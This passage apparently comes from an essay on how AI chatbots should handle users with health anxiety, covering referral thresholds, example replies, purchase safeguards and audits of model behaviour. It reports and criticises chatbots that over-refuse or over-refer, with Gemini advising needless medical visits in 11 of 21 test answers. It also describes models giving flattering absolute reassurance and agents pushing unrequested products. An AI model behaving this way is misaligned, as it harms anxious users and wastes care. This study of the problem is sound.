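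None of this shows that giving up reassurance is the part of CBT that works, because patients also learn to reconsider how likely a disease is and to pay less attention to their bodies. *Mediators in Internet-Based Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Severe Health Anxiety* (Hedman, Andersson and colleagues, 2013) reports a smaller trial, with 40 people in treatment and 41 in a control group. The trial tracked four possible mechanisms, which did not include reassurance seeking: how likely people thought disease was, how bad they thought it would be, how much they paid attention to bodily sensations, and how well they tolerated uncertainty. A trial that compared the same therapy with and without the ban on reassurance would be more informative for chatbot designers.

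### Higher mortality among people with hypochondriasis

Once a doctor or an assistant has recognised that someone has health anxiety, it is dangerous to treat each new symptom as part of it, as a large Swedish study shows. In *All-Cause and Cause-Specific Mortality Among Individuals With Hypochondriasis*, Mataix-Cols, Isomura and colleagues (2023) followed 4,129 people whom specialists had diagnosed with hypochondriasis between 1997 and 2020. They compared each person with ten people of the same sex and age from the same county.

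People with the diagnosis died at a rate of 8.5 per 1,000 a year, compared with 5.5 in the other group. After adjustment for differences such as income and education, their risk of death was 69% higher. Their risk of suicide was about four times as high: 29 of them died by suicide, when about five would have been expected at the other group's rate.

Natural causes accounted for about three-quarters of the extra deaths, although suicide had the largest relative increase. Death from heart and circulatory disease was 52% more likely, and death from respiratory disease was more than twice as likely. These people were therefore, on average, physically less healthy than their neighbours.

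The study does not show that health anxiety itself kills people. Most of those with the diagnosis had another psychiatric disorder at some point, and adjusting for depression cut the increase in the risk of death from 69% to 23%. In the same group, *Risk of substance-related problems in hypochondriasis* (Isomura, Österman and colleagues, 2026) found later alcohol or drug problems in 12.2% of people with the diagnosis and 4.7% of the others. Smoking could also explain some of the deaths from respiratory disease, but the mortality study had no data on it. Some doctors may also have mistaken the early signs of a fatal illness for hypochondriasis.

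For triage, the fact that these people became seriously ill matters more than the cause. They had a specialist's diagnosis, so they were probably more anxious than most people who worry about a headache, and their death rate doesn't apply to every anxious chatbot user. But they died of cancer about as often as everyone else, so a long history of false alarms doesn't justify ignoring a new lump.

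## What calibrated reassurance and referral would look like

An assistant needs a rule for referral, which here means advising someone to see a clinician. The rule should depend on how likely an illness is and how much harm would come from missing it or from referring someone unnecessarily. It can't depend on how frightened the person sounds, because anxious people fall ill too. In the 1970s, the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it, and the same reasoning works for referral.

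### The referral threshold

A person either has a serious disease or doesn't, and an assistant either refers her or doesn't, which gives four possible outcomes. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, show how Pauker and Kassirer reduced the four to two quantities. Applied to referral, *B* is how much better off an ill person is if she goes to the doctor, and *H* is how much worse off a healthy person is if she goes. If *p* is the probability of disease, referral does more good than harm on average when

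*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, which is the same as *p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

Suppose, as an invented example, that *H* is 1 and *B* is 99. The threshold is then 1%. To check this, imagine an assistant refers 1,000 people who each have a 1% chance of serious disease. The ten who are ill gain 99 units each, and the 990 who are healthy lose one unit each, so the total gains and losses are both 990.

An *H* of 1 might cover the fee and the lost morning. A needless referral can also cause days of worry before the appointment and follow-up tests for harmless findings. If these raise *H* to 4, the threshold becomes 4 in 103, or about 3.9%. Someone with a 2% chance of serious disease should then see a doctor if *H* is 1 but not if it is 4.

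This is the same as the earlier rule for the brain scan, except that *B* is now the benefit to an ill person minus the downsides of going. Doctors have not used the model widely. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, one reason is that its thresholds often look implausibly different from those doctors use in practice.

Taken literally, the formula gives anxious people a higher threshold, because a referral frightens them more. An assistant that worked this way would send a calm person with a 2% risk to the doctor but not an anxious person with the same risk, so it would miss more disease among anxious people. Reducing the worry would be better. If calmer wording brought *H* down from 4 to 2, the threshold would fall to about 2%, and the assistant could refer more people who might be ill without doing more harm than good.

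### Who sets the values

Any assistant that recommends care has a threshold for doing so, even if nobody has written it down. Developers set it through training and instructions, and fear of lawsuits may lead them to set it lower than a user would. If a company counted all of the harm of missed illness but only a hundredth of the harm of needless referral, the threshold in the example would fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,000. The assistant would then probably refer almost everyone with a headache.

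Users also differ in how much they mind each outcome. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how bad the decision-maker considers the harms of acting, compared with those of the disease. In their version, doubling that weight doubles the threshold. A woman who would lose a day's pay might reasonably choose to wait when someone with free time and good insurance would see a doctor.

A user can't set every value herself, because needless appointments also make other patients wait. Clinicians and patients could reasonably agree on a default threshold, which the developer would publish and users could adjust for non-urgent problems. An emergency threshold should be harder to change, since someone having a stroke is in no position to weigh up the options.

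### Why a purchase needs its own threshold

Pauker and Kassirer later added a decision about testing. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), they derived two thresholds. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower one, test between the two, and treat without testing above the higher one.

An assistant has more actions to choose from, and each needs its own values of *H* and *B*. For going to hospital tonight, *B* is only the extra benefit over going next week. That benefit is very large for a bleed around the brain and usually small for a slow-growing tumour.

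For a purchase, *p* also changes, from the probability that the person is seriously ill to the probability that she has a problem the product would relieve. Suppose a magnesium supplement has an *H* of 1, for its price and side effects, and a *B* of 4 if she is short of magnesium. The threshold is then 20%, so a 2% chance of a deficiency would not justify buying the tablets, even though a 2% chance of a serious disease could justify seeing a doctor. An agent that used the threshold for seeing a doctor to decide what to buy would therefore buy far too much.

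### From the threshold to an answer

Before it gives advice, the assistant should ask any question whose answer could move the probability across a threshold. Suppose 20 of every 10,000 people with a headache like the woman's have a bleed or something equally urgent, and the pain peaked within a minute in 80% of those 20 but only 3% of everyone else. Her risk is 0.2% before she answers, about 5% if she says the pain was sudden, and about 0.04% if she says it wasn't. Only the 5% risk is above a threshold of 1% or 3.9%, so her answer decides the advice.

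Asking whether the pain is worse in the morning would be much less useful, because the question could frighten her but couldn't change what she should do. In the earlier example, morning pain raised the chance of a tumour from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, which is still well below 1%.

The assistant should then state how likely the serious cause is, preferably as a number of people out of 1,000 or 10,000. AI tools often leave this out. Guo and colleagues cite a test in which two AI search tools answered questions from users worried about complications of medical procedures. The tools mentioned no more than 5% of the time that a complication was rare. If no good figure exists for people like the user, the assistant should say so rather than make one up.

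An assistant should also avoid promising that there is no risk. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) examined long mental health conversations with chatbots and found that the chatbots most often overstepped by giving absolute reassurance or promising zero risk. It recommends treating the avoidance of guarantees as a clinical boundary, not a matter of tone.

Recommending one action is better than listing several, because a list that runs from rest to the emergency department leaves the user to judge how urgent the problem is. The assistant should also give safety-netting advice that names only a few changes to act on and a date by which to see a doctor if the problem persists.

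The assistant should explain its reasoning fully once, since trials suggest that explanation reduces worry a little. If the user asks the same question again, the assistant should check whether anything has changed. If nothing has, it should gently say that there is no new information, without repeating its explanation. A symptom that has lasted three weeks is new information, even if the user describes it in the same words as on the first night.

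### A poor answer rewritten

Suppose the woman types at one in the morning that she has a headache and asks whether it could be a brain tumour. A poor answer might be: "Many things can cause a headache, including tension, dehydration, migraine, a brain tumour or a bleed. Warning signs include vomiting, blurred vision, weakness and pain that is worse in the morning. It's always safest to see a doctor. Shall I book an urgent appointment or order you a magnesium supplement?"

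This answer recommends a doctor before asking any questions, doesn't say how rare tumours are, and offers a product the user hadn't mentioned. A better reply would be: "Did the pain start suddenly and reach its worst within about a minute? Are you confused, weak or numb on one side, or struggling to see or speak? Do you have a fever with a stiff neck? If the answer to any of these is yes, call an ambulance now instead of replying. If not, how did the pain start, have you hit your head, and have you had headaches like this before?"

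The assistant gives the ambulance advice along with the questions because she might put the phone down without answering. Clinicians would have to settle the exact list, which should also cover things like pregnancy and cancer treatment.

She replies that the pain built up slowly during the evening, that she has none of those symptoms and hasn't hit her head, and that she has had similar headaches before. She has also slept badly for three nights. An assistant that handles this badly guarantees that she is fine and then gives her a reason to doubt it: "You're definitely fine, it's just tension. Tumours can start with mild headaches, though, so keep an eye on your symptoms and consider a scan for peace of mind."

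The better assistant answers: "This sounds like a tension headache, which often follows poor sleep. About one in 10,000 people with a headache like yours has a brain tumour, so you don't need a scan or a doctor tonight, and you can go back to bed. If the pain suddenly becomes severe, or you become confused or weak on one side, call an ambulance. If you still have it in a week, or it keeps coming back, see your GP." The one in 10,000 is the invented figure from earlier, and a real assistant would need a figure from studies of similar patients.

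Twenty minutes later she asks whether it is sure she doesn't have a tumour. The worse assistant says it is sure and offers to go through brain tumour symptoms with her so she can rule them out. The better assistant says: "Has anything changed since you described it? If not, my answer is the same. I can't make the risk zero, and hearing this again might help for only a few minutes. It's horrible to lie awake frightened. You could try leaving the question until morning to see whether the fear eases without another answer. If the pain changes in the ways I mentioned, call an ambulance."

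That reply checks for a new symptom before it mentions the repetition, and it doesn't end with an invitation to keep talking. It also describes what has happened in the conversation without telling her she has health anxiety, since one repeated question can't establish that.

### Safeguards for purchases

The simplest safeguard is for the assistant to offer a product only when the user asks for one. It could still say that a painkiller might help, but it wouldn't show a brand, a price or a buy button. This would probably work better than labelling promotions, which had little effect when a chatbot tried to sell books. It would also fit OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which says replies should benefit the user and not the company's revenue.

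If she does ask, the agent should get her approval for that purchase, even if she has already connected her pharmacy account. The confirmation could give equal prominence to the price, what the product is likely to do for her, and the option of waiting. But people get used to tapping "confirm", so this is probably a weaker protection than it looks.

A delay before buying would help separate needless purchases from needed ones, as a trip to the shop does now. In the earlier example, one-tap buying led to 225 needless purchases and 45 needed ones. If half of the needless buyers changed their minds overnight but only a tenth of those who needed the product did, about 112 needless purchases and 40 needed ones would remain. Some products, such as emergency contraception or a replacement asthma inhaler, can't wait.

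A pharmacist could ask about medicines missing from an agent's records and tell the user she doesn't need the product. Having a pharmacist review every order of vitamins would cost too much, so the check would make most sense for medicines that are new to the user, for people who already take prescription drugs, and for repeated orders. A pharmacist who works for the seller may also be reluctant to turn away a sale.

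Bookings need a lighter version of these safeguards. An agent could reserve a routine nine o'clock appointment at the user's request and let it lapse unless she confirms it in the morning. This would be a bad design for users whose risk is above the referral threshold, because they might sleep through a reminder and miss an appointment they need.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, supports the general idea. It calls for extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, and it lists wrong medication doses among the errors that models should reduce by expressing uncertainty and limiting the side effects of their actions. It also says that the company's products do not yet fully follow it. A developer still has to decide whether extra care means a second confirmation tap or an overnight wait, and no direct evidence yet shows which would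 prevent more unneeded treatment.

### The case against "better safe than sorry"

In a position paper, Guo and colleagues make the most direct argument that excessive caution is itself a safety problem. They say developers have trained chatbots to avoid one kind of harm so strongly that the chatbots cause another, especially to people with anxiety or OCD. Someone who fears contamination may clean until her skin is damaged, put off a necessary appointment because clinics seem dirty, or have tests that carry their own risks. A chatbot is unlikely to recommend any of this, but it may reinforce the fear that leads to it.

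They tested the idea in August 2025 with 21 questions based on the past or imagined worries of two members of the team who have or have had OCD. One of the two then labelled the answers without being told which chatbot had written them:

| Answers out of 21 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advised an unnecessary medical visit | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Acknowledged that the risk was low | 13 | 20 | 21 |
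| Recognised that anxiety might be involved | 7 | 8 | 9 |

In one question, a user asked about rabies because a dog had passed close by and they weren't sure whether it had touched them. Gemini advised washing any area that might have been exposed to saliva and contacting medical authorities immediately. GPT-5 and Qwen said the risk was very low, but neither answer took into account that uncertainty about contact is a classic worry in OCD.

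Doctors had assessed another user's chest pain as harmless more than 20 times and had advised against seeking more reassurance. Gemini told the user to see a provider if worried. GPT-5 said an emergency was unlikely, advised against going to the emergency room, suggested ways to manage anxiety, and explained that new or severe symptoms would be different. GPT-5's reply is close to the behaviour described above, which suggests that a general-purpose model could already do much of it in 2025.

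This is weak evidence of how common over-caution is. The questions came from people who were looking for over-caution, and a second person who labelled ten of the answers agreed only moderately with the first. More importantly, the test didn't include anyone who needed care. A chatbot that told every user to stay at home would also have scored zero for unnecessary visits, so Qwen's zero doesn't show that its advice was safe.

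Guo and colleagues also answer the objection that caution does less harm overall because a missed illness is so much worse than a needless visit. They reply that anxious people shouldn't have to suffer for everyone else's safety, and that an assistant with better judgement could be less cautious without becoming reckless. The second reply is much stronger. Without better judgement, fewer false alarms would mean more missed bleeds, which would harm some people in order to spare others worry. Asking about sudden onset reduces both false alarms and missed bleeds because it separates people who have a bleed from those who are needlessly worried.

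Guo and colleagues accept avoiding chatbots as clinical advice for anxious users, but not as a reason to leave the chatbots' design alone, because many people don't know they have a disorder. In one study the paper cites, people with OCD waited an average of about five years for a diagnosis, and in another, about 13 years.

### Tests with anxious users

Models often fail to respond to repeated worry in the way the specification above recommends. For a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, Wang (2026), in *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction*, turned 360 Reddit posts by people seeking reassurance into prompts for four models. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each reply showed certain behaviours, three of which bear directly on the specification:

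| Share of replies that | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen 3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave excessive certainty | 82% | 68% | 98% | 96% |
| Encouraged further discussion | 91% | 69% | 3% | 1% |
| Named the pattern of seeking reassurance | 20% | 38% | 19% | 23% |

The models failed in different ways. Qwen and Gemma usually gave a firm verdict and stopped, while GPT-5.4 and Claude were somewhat less certain but kept the conversation going. In one example, a 21-year-old feared that thinking about the nerve disease ALS could cause it. GPT-5.4 said no, recommended a single non-emergency appointment, explained that reassurance would help only briefly, and suggested slow breathing. It then offered to go through the frightening symptoms one by one, which invited the checking it had just warned about.

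The judge counted GPT-5.4's "no" in that reply as excessive certainty, although thinking about ALS can't cause it. The 68% to 98% figures must therefore include some correct, plain answers. Only a third of the prompts concerned threats to health or safety, and GPT-5.4 judged its own replies along with the other models'. Each model also replied only once, which makes the low figures for naming the pattern less damning, because a model should not always name it in its first reply.

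*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger audit with more reassuring results. An AI model played users with five psychological vulnerabilities in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Concerning behaviour was lowest with users who had OCD and with those who mainly wanted reassurance. It was also generally lower in newer models, apart from xAI's Grok. However, none of the simulated users had health anxiety, and a judge who also scores replies to people with psychosis may rate a soothing reply to someone with OCD as only mildly concerning.

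Weilnhammer and colleagues also found that concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, so tests of a single reply will miss some of it. In *Is AI making your crisis worse?*, an account of the research, the psychologist Goichman-Magril (2026) explains that replacing a single reply when a conversation was escalating also improved what followed. This is a reason to respond to the second or third repetition of a question instead of waiting for the twentieth.

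A response can score well for supportive conversation by doing the opposite of what a therapist would want. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured "advice restraint", the ability to listen without rushing to give advice. In one scenario, a teacher has found a lump near her collarbone, already has an appointment, and wants comfort. She says reassurance helps for about 12 minutes. AI judges gave GPT-4.1 a 9.0 out of 10 for restraint and GPT-5 a 4.5.

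GPT-4.1 earned its score partly by offering to reassure her a hundred times if she needed it. GPT-5 ignored her request to be heard and gave her a list of coping suggestions, one of which was to confine the worry to five minutes at seven in the evening. But that suggestion is closer to what therapists do when they ask patients to wait before seeking relief. The score is a fair measure of whether a model holds back advice, but it poorly reflects whether the model helps someone break the cycle of worry and reassurance.

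Huang and colleagues picked this scenario and three others, out of 30, because GPT-5 had fallen furthest behind GPT-4.1 on them. Across all 30, GPT-5 scored an average of 2.44 points lower, and the later GPT-5.4 recovered most of that gap. A single instruction to reflect the user's feelings and not advise unless asked raised GPT-5's score by 3.46 points, though the improvement was about half as large with other AI judges. Developers can therefore change this behaviour easily. For health worries, they would need to write an instruction that encourages sympathy without also encouraging endless reassurance.

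*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) tested whether a patient's manner affects a model's judgement of urgency. In each of 100 cases, spanning four levels of urgency, a simulated patient revealed the symptoms over several messages. The patient reported them accurately, exaggerated them, played them down, or, as a "cyberchondriac", clung to a self-diagnosis. The correct level of urgency was the same in all four versions of each case.

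The strongest models learned to recognise the patient's style, giving the correct one a probability of about 80% by the middle of the conversation. But their judgements of urgency barely improved as more symptoms emerged. Several models did better when told which style they had identified, so they had the information but weren't using it reliably. Even when patients described their symptoms accurately, the models classified 54% to 95% of "urgent" cases as "emergency".

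Samanta and colleagues tested only Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, which are far behind current ones, so their error rates probably don't apply to today's assistants. The study's design is more useful, because developers could give a new assistant the same symptoms in a calm and a frightened version and check that it recommends the same level of care for both, changing only the wording of its reply.

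### Warmth, privacy and new symptoms

Refusing to repeat an answer can seem cold, especially to someone who is alone at night. Pan's experience in *Can I Trust My Body?* is a good reason to take this objection seriously, because he valued being able to ask ChatGPT for reassurance repeatedly without feeling guilty. But he also had treatment, and friends who could stay on the phone or go with him, so his case is weaker evidence about people who have only the chatbot.

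An assistant can be kind without telling the woman again whether she has the disease. It can acknowledge that she is frightened, remind her that the safety-netting advice still applies, and suggest that she wake her partner or ring a friend. If it refused to talk, she might open another chatbot and start again, just as many health-anxious patients find someone else to ask. Nobody has shown that pointing out the loop of reassurance-seeking works better than patiently repeating the answer, and a trial should compare the two before developers make either the default.

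Inferring from someone's messages that she has an anxiety disorder may also seem intrusive. Guo and colleagues strongly oppose giving AI companies details of people's mental health, but they also want models to pick up signs of anxiety from how a question is phrased. These positions are compatible only if the inference stays within the conversation. An assistant can notice that a user has repeated a question after 20 minutes without storing a diagnosis or passing one to an advertiser, an insurer or its own shop.

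The harder case is someone who asks the same question in a new chat every night. The assistant can't recognise that pattern without remembering earlier conversations. Users could choose to turn on memory for this purpose, and could see and delete what it holds. Many of those who would benefit wouldn't turn it on, so the assistant would miss some cases like this. That seems better than keeping a hidden record of who is anxious, particularly as a wrong label could lead the assistant to dismiss a real illness.

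When a user reports a new symptom, the assistant should always return to its first questions and apply the same threshold as for anyone else. Earlier normal results count only for the problem they tested. Twenty reassuring assessments make it much less likely that the same chest pain is dangerous, but they are little help in judging a new pain that spreads down the arm. If the woman with the headache writes that her left hand has gone numb, the assistant should tell her to call an ambulance, even if it has spent the past hour helping her not to ask about tumours.

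This may be difficult for chatbots, because almost anything can seem to fit a familiar explanation. ChatGPT once attributed Pan's state to sedating medication, darkness and anxiety about travelling, then explained each new detail he gave in the same way. It may well have been right. To help catch cases where the familiar explanation is wrong, an assistant could assess each new symptom as if a calm stranger had reported it, and only then consider what it knows about the user's worries.
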